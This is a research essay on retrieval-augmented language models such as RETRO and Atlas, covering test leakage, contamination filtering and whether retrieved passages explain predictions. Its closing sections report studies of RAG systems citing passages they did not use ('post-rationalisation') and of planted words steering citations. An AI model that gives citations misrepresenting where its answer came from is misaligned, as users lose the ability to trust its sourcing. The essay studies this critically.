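When a model writes its own text, no test text exists for it to find. Wang and colleagues had both models continue 5,000 prompts and counted the texts that got stuck repeating a phrase at the end:

| Size of RETRO | GPT | RETRO |
|---|---|---|
| 148 million | 2.86% | 2.26% |
| 410 million | 1.70% | 1.50% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.44% | 0.96% |
| 9.5 billion | 1.40% | 1.12% |

For the largest models, this is a difference of 14 texts out of 5,000, which could be chance, but all four sizes improved, so the effect is probably real. Wang and colleagues suggest that retrieved human writing keeps the model from degenerating. This may still involve copying, since a model that copies human sentences has less opportunity to repeat its own. Human raters found hardly any difference in quality. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave RETRO 3.83 for fluency and 3.73 for relevance to the prompt,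 and GPT 3.82 and 3.72.

Retrieving from Wikipedia made the 1.5-billion-parameter model somewhat more accurate, but still far from reliable. Wang and colleagues compared output written with and without retrieval against reference texts. When the models always chose the most probable token, retrieval reduced the rate of names that didn't occur in the reference text from 39.9 to 37.4 percent on factual prompts, and raised the share of output that the reference text supported from 12.9 to 16.7 percent. When the models chose tokens partly at random, these differences almost vanished (52.4 to 52.1 percent and 2.9 to 3.1 percent). On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, retrieval raised accuracy from 22.2 to 23.9 percent with one prompt format and from 23.4 to 24.8 percent with another.

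An experiment on offensive language gives clearer evidence that the content of the retrieved passages affects what RETRO writes. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues generated 25 continuations and checked whether at least one was toxic. This happened for 37 percent of prompts with GPT, 40 percent with RETRO and its normal database, and 35 percent when RETRO searched only Wikipedia. RETRO's weights didn't change between the last two tests, so the difference must come from the passages. Leakage can't explain the difference, though RETRO could have copied offensive words from the passages.

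### Passages in the prompt

Wang and colleagues also returned to question answering. After training on Natural Questions, their RETRO gave 40.9 percent exact answers, less than DeepMind's 45.5 percent. They put this down to the smaller amount of text in its original training. They then built a variant called RETRO++, which receives the best passage in its prompt, as ordinary text before the question, and the remaining passages through cross-attention. These are the best results for each system, including on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions:

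| System | How the passages reach the model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | no passages | 36.1% | 45.1% |
| RETRO | cross-attention | 40.9% | 59.9% |
| GPT with retrieval | prompt | 50.9% | 60.9% |
| RETRO++ | both | 54.1% | 66.7% |

On Natural Questions, retrieved passages help GPT, which receives them in its prompt, about three times as much as they help RETRO, which receives them through cross-attention. This fits DeepMind's guess that RETRO relies too little on its encoder, the small network that prepares retrieved text for cross-attention. On TriviaQA, however, both methods work almost equally well, so the encoder can supply facts that RETRO uses.

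RETRO++ beats GPT with retrieval on both collections, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to its training with retrieval. But RETRO++ also receives more passages, and a fair test of the training would give both models the same ones. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who invented the first home video security system. GPT receives only the first passage, which is about the company Sanders Associates, and outputs that name. RETRO++ also receives the third passage, which names Marie Van Brittan Brown.

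### Removing the encoder after training

NVIDIA's group later found that a model could benefit from training with retrieval even without the encoder. In *InstructRetro*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) started with a GPT model of 43 billion parameters that had already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. They added RETRO's retrieval layers, bringing it to 48 billion parameters, and trained it on another 100 billion tokens with retrieval from a database of 1.2 trillion tokens. For comparison, they trained the original GPT on the same 100 billion tokens without retrieval.

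DeepMind had also added retrieval to pretrained models, but it froze the old weights and trained only the new layers. Switching retrieval off in those models restores the original model exactly, so any benefit must depend on the new layers. NVIDIA trained all the weights together, which reduced perplexity further and allowed training with retrieval to change the rest of the network.

On held-out text, the retrieval models did as well as GPT models four times their size, and their advantage didn't shrink between 8 and 48 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues excluded the held-out 1 percent of their text from the database to prevent leakage, but they don't describe searching the database for near-copies of it. The Daniel Radcliffe article showed that removing a document isn't enough when other websites have copied it.

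Their search may miss some of these copies because they compressed the search keys to save memory. When they searched for 10,000 chunks that were in the database, the chunk itself was among the 2,000 nearest results only 93 percent of the time. RETRO receives only the two nearest results, so it could miss an exact copy more than 7 percent of the time. Missed copies limit the effect of leakage but don't prevent it.

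The last stage of training was instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples to follow requests. Wang and colleagues switched the encoder off for this stage because they had no good neighbours for the examples. They then tested the finished model with the encoder on and off. In every test, the models had the relevant text in their prompts, either from a search or from the test itself. Some of the results were:

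| Test | GPT | RETRO, encoder off | RETRO, encoder on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| TriviaQA | 78.1 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.4 | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 70.7 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| NarrativeQA | 53.9 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| Questions about a car manual | 58.2 | 63.5 | 63.2 |

The first two rows give percentages of exactly correct answers, and the others give F1 scores, which also reward partly correct answers. On eight tests with short answers, RETRO did 7 percent better than GPT on average with the encoder off and 6 percent better with it on. On four tests with longer answers, the improvement was about 10 percent either way.

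This doesn't mean that the model can do without retrieved text. The encoder received the two best passages, which were already in the prompt, so the model could still read them with the encoder switched off. It is also not surprising that the encoder added nothing, since the model's final training stage had not used it.

With the encoder off, RETRO has the same structure as GPT and differs only in its weights, so its advantage must come from what those weights learned during training with retrieval. It can't come from leaked text in the 1.2-trillion-token database, because the model doesn't search that database during the tests. Both models also trained on the same text, so any test questions in it were available to both. This is perhaps the best evidence from any RETRO experiment that retrieval does something other than expose test text.

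Wang and colleagues suppose that training with retrieval makes a model better at using the information in its context, which could mean better understanding or just better copying. On tests such as SQuAD, the answer is usually a phrase in the supplied text, so a model that has learned to find and repeat useful words should do well. The gain is smallest on TriviaQA, where GPT already scores 78.1 percent. The result is compatible with the Swedish finding that RETRO's gains come from copying, although here copying would be a useful skill.

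The experiment also lacks a control in which the model trains with irrelevant passages. Rashiti and colleagues ran a related control on their much smaller model, replacing the neighbours with the input itself, and most of the improvement on Wikitext103 remained. Some of NVIDIA's improvement could likewise come from training with additional layers rather than from the retrieved text. Repeating a training run of this size is expensive, but the control could use one of NVIDIA's smaller models.

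### Filtering the search results

Measuring how retrieval affects ordinary text prediction requires removing copies of the test text. Cleaning a whole database for every test would be very slow at this scale, so Shao and colleagues searched their 1.4-trillion-token database first and cleaned the results afterwards. For each test passage, they retrieved 1,000 documents of up to 256 words, removed duplicates and anything too similar to the test text, and gave the model the three highest-ranked documents left. Removing a document doesn't change the order of the others, so the model receives the same three documents as it would from a cleaned database, as long as at least three are left after filtering. There can be exceptions when the duplicates aren't exact. Researchers can compare different filters quickly because none of them requires a new search.

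The test passages had 1,024 tokens. The first half was the search query and the model had to predict the second half. Shao and colleagues' standard filter removed a document if its 13-gram similarity to the second half was at least 0.8, as in RETRO's filter, or if the two shared a run of 32 tokens. (One appendix gives 13 instead of 32.) A short calculation shows why the second rule is needed. Suppose the second half has 380 words and a retrieved document is an exact excerpt of 256 words from it. The excerpt contains 244 13-grams, all of which are among the 368 in the test text:

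$$J=\frac{244}{368}\approx 0.66$$

The similarity limit would let this perfect copy through, simply because it is shorter than the text it was copied from.

With the full database and the standard filter, retrieval lowered the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 4.09 to 3.50 on RedPajama, an open collection of web pages, books, code and papers, and from 7.18 to 6.57 on a separate set of scientific papers. Loss fell by 11 and 4.5 percent respectively. Shao and colleagues attribute the small benefit that survived their stricter 8-word filter to documents with a similar meaning but little shared wording. This is plausible, but copying could also account for some of the benefit, because the stricter filter, like RETRO's 12.5 percent limit, still lets through text that shares short phrases with the test text, and three documents of 256 words can contain many of them.

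### Gains in perplexity and gains in knowledge

Shao and colleagues also tested Llama 2 with smaller databases from a single source, which allows a comparison they don't discuss themselves. It suggests that lower perplexity and better answers depend on different kinds of retrieved text:

| Database | Perplexity on RedPajama | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.09 | 26.6% | 64.1% |
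| Wikipedia (2018) | 4.06 | 34.6% | 72.6% |
| research preprints | 3.87 | 26.4% | 62.3% |
| code from GitHub | 3.95 | 26.4% | 64.2% |
| everything | 3.50 | 34.6% | 77.0% |

Wikipedia provides the entire gain on Natural Questions but hardly affects perplexity. Preprints provide about a third of the full reduction in loss but don't help with the questions at all. RedPajama contains preprints and code, which share many set phrases, formulas and standard passages, and a model can predict these better when it can retrieve similar documents. Someone choosing a source by perplexity alone would therefore much prefer preprints to Wikipedia, which would be the wrong choice for answering questions.

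The gain on Natural Questions is also unlikely to come from leaked test questions. Shao and colleagues' standard filter can't rule this out alone, because for questions it uses only the similarity limit, and questions are far too short to reach it. A question of 15 words has three 13-grams and a document of 256 words has 244, so even a page containing both the question and its answer has a similarity of only about 1 percent. But the stricter filter, which checks for shared runs of 8 words, hardly changed the results on Natural Questions either. More importantly, Wikipedia alone gives the full gain. The people who wrote the reference answers worked from Wikipedia in 2018, so its articles contain the facts, but there is no reason to expect them to contain the test questions.

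Retrieval helped less on tasks that required more than finding a fact. With the full database, Llama 2 gained 12.9 points on TriviaQA and 8.0 on Natural Questions, but only 3.5 on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and 2.8 on MedQA, a medical exam. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model matched the 12-billion-parameter version on TriviaQA and Natural Questions once it could search 100 billion tokens. On the exams, Pythia models scored close to random guessing even with retrieval. Shao and colleagues conclude that models learn early in training to extract an answer from a passage, but that reasoning with retrieved text requires a more capable model. The database may also lack suitable sources for the exams, such as textbooks.

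### Retrieving single tokens

kNN-LM makes a useful comparison because its use of retrieved text is so simple. In DeepMind's experiment on Wikitext103, with Wikipedia as the database, kNN-LM reached a test perplexity of 19.54, which is 84 percent of RETRO's reduction in loss. The two systems may have improved on different tokens, though.

The difference should be much larger when the database contains copies of the test text. Borgeaud and colleagues gave the retrieved tokens a fixed weight of 0.118, the value that worked best on the validation articles. Suppose the language model gives the right word a probability of 5 percent and all the retrieved tokens agree on it. The result is

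$$0.118\times 1+0.882\times 0.05\approx 0.16$$

so even a perfect copy raises the probability only to 16 percent. RETRO has no such ceiling, which helps explain how its perplexity could fall to 3.92 when it searched all of MassiveText. A higher weight would let kNN-LM exploit copies more fully, but it would also do more damage whenever the retrieved tokens were wrong.

Nobody is likely to test this on RETRO's full database. kNN-LM stores a vector for every token, so it needs 15 terabytes for the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, while RETRO needs 0.2. At that rate, all of MassiveText would need about 6,700 terabytes, compared with 93 for RETRO. On smaller databases, much more of kNN-LM's gain survived on books than on Wikipedia articles when Drozdov and colleagues removed long shared runs. Together with the results for Llama 2, this suggests that how much of the gain from retrieval survives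 cleaning depends heavily on how often the test text repeats what is in the database.

### Searching the live web

Search-time contamination, in which AI agents find test answers on the web, is harder to control. Nobody can clean the web before a test, but testers could filter search results before the agent reads them, much as Shao and colleagues did. The testers would have to filter after every search, because an agent that has read one leaked page can use it to write its next query. A limit on document similarity wouldn't be enough, because a page can contain a short test question and its answer even if almost all of the page is other text.

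## What a retrieved passage explains about a prediction

Borgeaud and colleagues claimed that retrieval makes a model's output more transparent as well as improving its predictions. The output of a large language model is hard to interpret, they wrote, but a RETRO user can "directly visualise or modify the neighbours".

There is a good case for using retrieved passages to explain RETRO's predictions. When an ordinary language model completes a sentence with the right date, nothing shows where the date came from, because training has spread such facts over billions of parameters. With RETRO, a user can print the retrieved passages, which are real inputs to the calculation, unlike an explanation that a model writes afterwards. They are also short enough to read, since two neighbours with their continuations total 256 tokens.

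A user can also delete or change a passage and run the model again. Removing the influence of a training document is much harder because it usually requires retraining the model. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore suggested removing private or offensive text from the database after training. In NVIDIA's test with offensive language, RETRO produced toxic text for fewer prompts when it searched only Wikipedia, which indicates that this can work.

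But the passages only show what RETRO received. How much they explain depends on what the model did with them.

### Source, influence and generalisation

Suppose RETRO predicts a date correctly and a retrieved passage contains the same date. Someone who presents the passage as the explanation could be making any of three claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Source: the predicted words appear in this passage | A text search |
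| Influence: this passage changed the prediction | The same prediction with the passage removed or replaced |
| Generalisation: the model applied a similar case to the new text | An effect that remains when the passage has the same meaning in other words, and weakens when it has the same words but a different meaning |

A retrieved passage can contain the date that the model predicts without influencing the prediction, if the model would have predicted that date anyway. A passage that doesn't contain the date can still influence the prediction, for example by making related words more likely. The model can only generalise from a passage that influences its prediction, but influence isn't enough to show generalisation, because the model may have copied the text.

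### The annotated examples

Borgeaud and colleagues published the first four chunks of four test articles, with the two best retrieved passages for each of the first three chunks. They coloured every token in two ways. One colouring shows the loss without retrieval minus the loss with it. The colour scale stops at 0.5, where retrieval has multiplied the token's probability by $e^{0.5}\approx 1.65$, so a rise from 50 to 83 percent looks the same as a rise from 1 to 99 percent.

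The other colouring uses the "longest common prefix", the same measure that Norlund and colleagues later used for their buckets. Despite its name, it counts matching tokens backwards from each token. It ignores the model's predictions, so it can only show a source, while the loss colouring is evidence that the retrieved passage influenced the prediction. A token whose prediction improves without any overlap with the passage would be the best candidate for generalisation.

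For the Daniel Radcliffe article, the retrieved near-copies of the second and third chunks are clearly a source, and the sharp drop in loss is strong evidence that they influenced the prediction. Copying explains the result, so there is no reason to infer generalisation.

The fourth chunk would be a better test of generalisation. It mentions that The Trevor Project, a charity, gave Radcliffe its Hero Award in 2011, and the passages retrieved for the third chunk contain the same facts in a different order and partly in different words. But Borgeaud and colleagues comment only on the two copied chunks.

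Starting from the first 100 decimals of pi, RETRO generated more digits with and without retrieval. Without retrieval, it added two correct digits and then made an error, but with retrieval it added more than 350 correct digits, which also appear in the retrieved passages. A language model can't guess the digits of pi from similar cases, so this is a clear example of copying. The model's failure without retrieval is also good evidence that the passages influenced its output.

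The Wikipedia article on the 2021 novel *Great Circle* quotes a review from *Publishers Weekly*. RETRO retrieved passages, written before the article, about the reception of other books. They contain the magazine's name, and RETRO's loss on the name fell considerably. The passages are a source for the name, but not for the fact that the magazine reviewed *Great Circle*.

It is harder to judge whether RETRO generalised here. One passage has "Publishers Weekly wrote" followed by a quotation, as the new article does, so the model could copy the next few tokens once it had predicted "Publishers". In the new article, "Publishers" follows "In its starred review,", but one of the passages continues "review," with "writing", so copying the next word from there would have been wrong. The colours would look the same whether RETRO recognised that an article about a novel was about to quote a review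 or made every word in the passages a little more likely.

A retrieved passage on the 2018 All-Ireland football final probably helped RETRO predict the team name "Tyrone" in an article on the 2021 final. The passage contained the name, and Tyrone happened to reach the final again. If another team had taken Tyrone's place, the same passage could have made the prediction worse. The passage is not evidence of who played in 2021, so a reader would be mistaken to treat it as support for the sentence.

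The new article gives the original dates of the Tokyo Paralympics, 25 August to 6 September 2020. One retrieved passage, written before the postponement, gives these dates as the plan but also contains the dates of a badminton championship. The other contains both the original dates and the new ones in 2021. Because the passages contain several sets of dates, RETRO may have needed to make some use of their meaning to predict the right ones. But the second passage introduces the original dates with "Originally", as the article does, so matching words could have been enough.

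Borgeaud and colleagues selected these examples, so they show that RETRO can use passages in different ways, but not how often it does. The loss colouring measures the effect of retrieval as a whole, so attributing that effect to one passage is an inference, though a fairly safe one in the pi and Daniel Radcliffe examples.

### When the text matches, and when it doesn't

When a long run of RETRO's output matches a retrieved passage word for word, the match is good evidence that the text came from that passage and that the passage influenced the prediction. A reader can use the match to check a quotation or discover that a test article has leaked. But it is no evidence that the model generalised from similar cases, because copying alone would produce the same words.

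A retrieved passage that has no overlap with the text being predicted may explain very little about the prediction, however relevant it seems, because Norlund and colleagues found no net benefit from retrieval on tokens without overlap. The passage could still explain an improvement on an individual token, but its resemblance to the text isn't enough to show this.

A defender of RETRO can reply that restating a retrieved fact in a new context is a useful form of generalisation, even if the name or date stays the same. Rewording a date would serve no purpose. In the Paralympics example, RETRO did more than repeat a page, because it used a date from an old announcement in a sentence about a postponed event.

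I think this reply is right about usefulness.

A model that merely favoured any date in its passages could have made the same prediction, so it is still unclear what the passage explains. To tell whether the model used what the passage says about the date, one would have to change that text and keep the date the same.

### Why a retrieved passage may not have been used

A frozen BERT model selects the passages by their similarity to the previous chunk. It has no information about the next chunk and was trained without RETRO, so nothing ensures that RETRO will use the passages. When Borgeaud and colleagues restricted the search to Wikipedia, the neighbours tended to come from articles two or three links away from the query's article, compared with more than five for random articles. The search therefore finds related text, but this isn't evidence that RETRO uses it.

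One passage retrieved for the *Great Circle* article looks more important than it can have been. The article's second chunk describes a Hollywood actress who wants to make a film about a vanished aviator, and the passage is about a director who makes a film about a forgotten actress. But RETRO uses this passage to predict the third chunk, which is about reviews and sales. The passage mentions neither, so its resemblance to the second chunk isn't evidence of reasoning by analogy.

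Attention weights can't show how much a retrieved passage contributed to a prediction. The weights in the cross-attention layer always add up to 1, so the retrieved tokens receive weight even if none of them is useful, and later layers may make little use of that layer's output. The encoder also attends to the query chunk while it processes a passage, so its vectors contain information from both texts.

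A passage can also influence a prediction without being among those retrieved for the previous chunk, because self-attention passes on information from earlier lookups. With two neighbours per lookup, 62 passages can affect the last chunk of a 2,048-token text, 60 of them only indirectly.

In a text RETRO generated about beavers, the third chunk mentions that beavers steer with their flat tails. Neither of the displayed passages retrieved for the second chunk mentions steering, but one retrieved for the first chunk compares a beaver's tail to a rudder. The idea could have come from that passage or from RETRO's parameters, since it is a common fact about beavers.

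In the same chunk, RETRO writes that beavers gnaw at rocks. One retrieved passage describes them picking up rocks and gnawing at trees, so RETRO may have mixed up the two actions. The passage helps a reader notice and correct the error, even without proof that it influenced the prediction.

### Tests for a single prediction

To measure influence on one token $x_i$, one can compare its probability with the retrieved passages $R$ and with a changed set $R'$:

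$$\Delta_i=\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i},R)-\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i},R')$$

The simplest way to test a passage's effect on a prediction is to turn retrieval off, as in the annotated examples. But this removes every retrieved passage, along with the cross-attention layers. Rashiti and colleagues found that most of their small model's improvement on Wikitext103 came from the additional layers and their training, so RETRO[ON] could have a lower loss even if the passages didn't help.

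Replacing one passage with an unrelated one of the same length avoids this problem because the layers stay active. Trying several replacements would be better than trying one, since any change to the input can shift the probabilities a little.

Replacing one passage at a time can still give a misleading result when the passages are duplicates. The two neighbours in the Daniel Radcliffe example are almost identical. For illustration, suppose RETRO gives the right word a probability of 97 percent with both copies, 95 percent with either one, and 5 percent with neither. Replacing one copy then raises the loss by only 0.02, while replacing both raises it by 2.97. Someone who tested each passage separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much.

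Editing a fact gives more specific evidence. If one changes "25 August" to "18 August" in all the passages and RETRO then predicts "18 August", it must have taken the date from them. One could then restore "25 August" but attach it to another event. If RETRO still predicted it for the Paralympics, it would be relying on the date's presence in the passages, regardless of which event they attach it to.

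No published study appears to have replaced or edited individual passages in RETRO and measured the effect on a single prediction. The closest experiments, by Norlund and colleagues, Doostmohammadi and colleagues, and Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann, report only totals or averages over many predictions.

### Editing facts in Atlas

*Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Farahani and Johansson, 2024) tests Atlas, a question-answering model trained together with its own search system, by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a wrong answer of the same type. The study used about 1,250 questions and kept only those that Atlas answered correctly both with and without a passage. The edited passage therefore contradicted an answer that Atlas could give without it.

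For each passage, they compared the probabilities of the wrong and the right answer:

$$Y=\ln\frac{P(\text{wrong answer}\mid\text{passage})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{passage})}$$

The effect of the edit is the increase in $Y$. If Atlas did not use the passage, the effect would be zero. Suppose Atlas assigns 84 percent probability to the right answer and 0.1 percent to the wrong one with the original passage, but 1 percent to the right answer and 95 percent to the wrong one with the edited passage. $Y$ then rises from −6.7 to 4.6, so the effect is 11.3.

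Farahani and Johansson illustrate the model's behaviour with the question "What is the capital of Sweden?":

| Content of the passage | Atlas's answer | Probability of that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm as Sweden's capital from 1634 (unedited) | Stockholm | 84% |
| Milan as Sweden's capital from 1634 | Milan | 95% |
| Milan's fame in Sweden | Milan | 98% |
| Milan as "the capital", with no country named | Stockholm | 51% |
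| Milan's fame, with no country named | Stockholm | 67% |
| Milan as Italy's capital from 1634 | Stockholm | 64% |

The second row is clear evidence that the passage influenced the answer. The third is more worrying, because the passage doesn't say that Milan is a capital. In these examples, Atlas chose Milan whenever the passage also mentioned Sweden. This looks more like matching names than understanding the passage.

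The larger experiment gave a more favourable result than this one question. Farahani and Johansson added noise to the words for either the subject (such as "Sweden") or the relation (such as "capital of"), and found that both mattered about equally to whether Atlas relied on the passage. So, on average, Atlas's use of the passage did depend on how the passage connected the two names.

Researchers who studied Atlas, another retrieval-augmented language model, concluded that it relies more on the retrieved passage than on its memory when it can use either. They also reported a much larger effect in cases where the answer changed than in cases where it stayed the same. This is weak evidence, because they sorted the cases by the model's answer, and one would expect a larger effect where the answer changed.

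The passages were mostly single sentences built from templates, but tests with real retrieved documents gave similar results. The findings may not apply to RETRO, because it continues ordinary text and, DeepMind guesses, relies less on its encoder than some question-answering systems do.

### Whether a cited passage was used

Many newer systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from retrieved passages and often cites them. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish a correct citation, where the passage supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the passage also helped to cause the statement. They use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that happens to agree.

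They point out that changing the relevant information in a faithfully cited passage should change the answer or how the model reaches it. Their experiment instead tested whether irrelevant text could attract a citation. They took short statements, usually two to four tokens long, from answers by Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, and appended them to other passages. The model then cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases if it was a random document, 57 percent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent if the model had already cited it for something else.

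Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without the planted words. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. Without the planted words, the model cited these passages again every time, because the researchers had selected them on that basis. The rate of 79 to 90 percent with the planted words is therefore not evidence that the words caused the citations.

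Planting four words in relevant passages that the model had not cited moved the citation in 14.0 percent of cases on Natural Questions, and in 9.1, 14.8 and 2.9 percent on three other collections. The control rate for these passages was zero. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers were about as easy to mislead.

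This shows that shared wording can determine which passage is cited, but it doesn't show whether the answer came from the article about Ledger or from the model's training.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the cause of a citation. They ran the model on the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured how this changed its preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. Values at the name in the question, such as "Uganda", could restore or prevent a citation, although the question was identical in both runs. Values at the answer word were not among the most decisive.

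The researchers infer that the model decides whether to cite a document partly by matching names, in a process that can run separately from answering. Their evidence comes from one model, and the detailed analysis covers only one type of sentence. They measured the decision to cite, not whether the document had produced the answer, so the model could cite a passage because names matched and still have used that passage to answer.

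RETRO doesn't write citations, but a person who credits a prediction to the neighbour that shares the most words with it can still credit the wrong passage. If someone pasted four words from a finished prediction into an unrelated neighbour, the overlap colouring would highlight them, even though the pasted words had played no part in the prediction.
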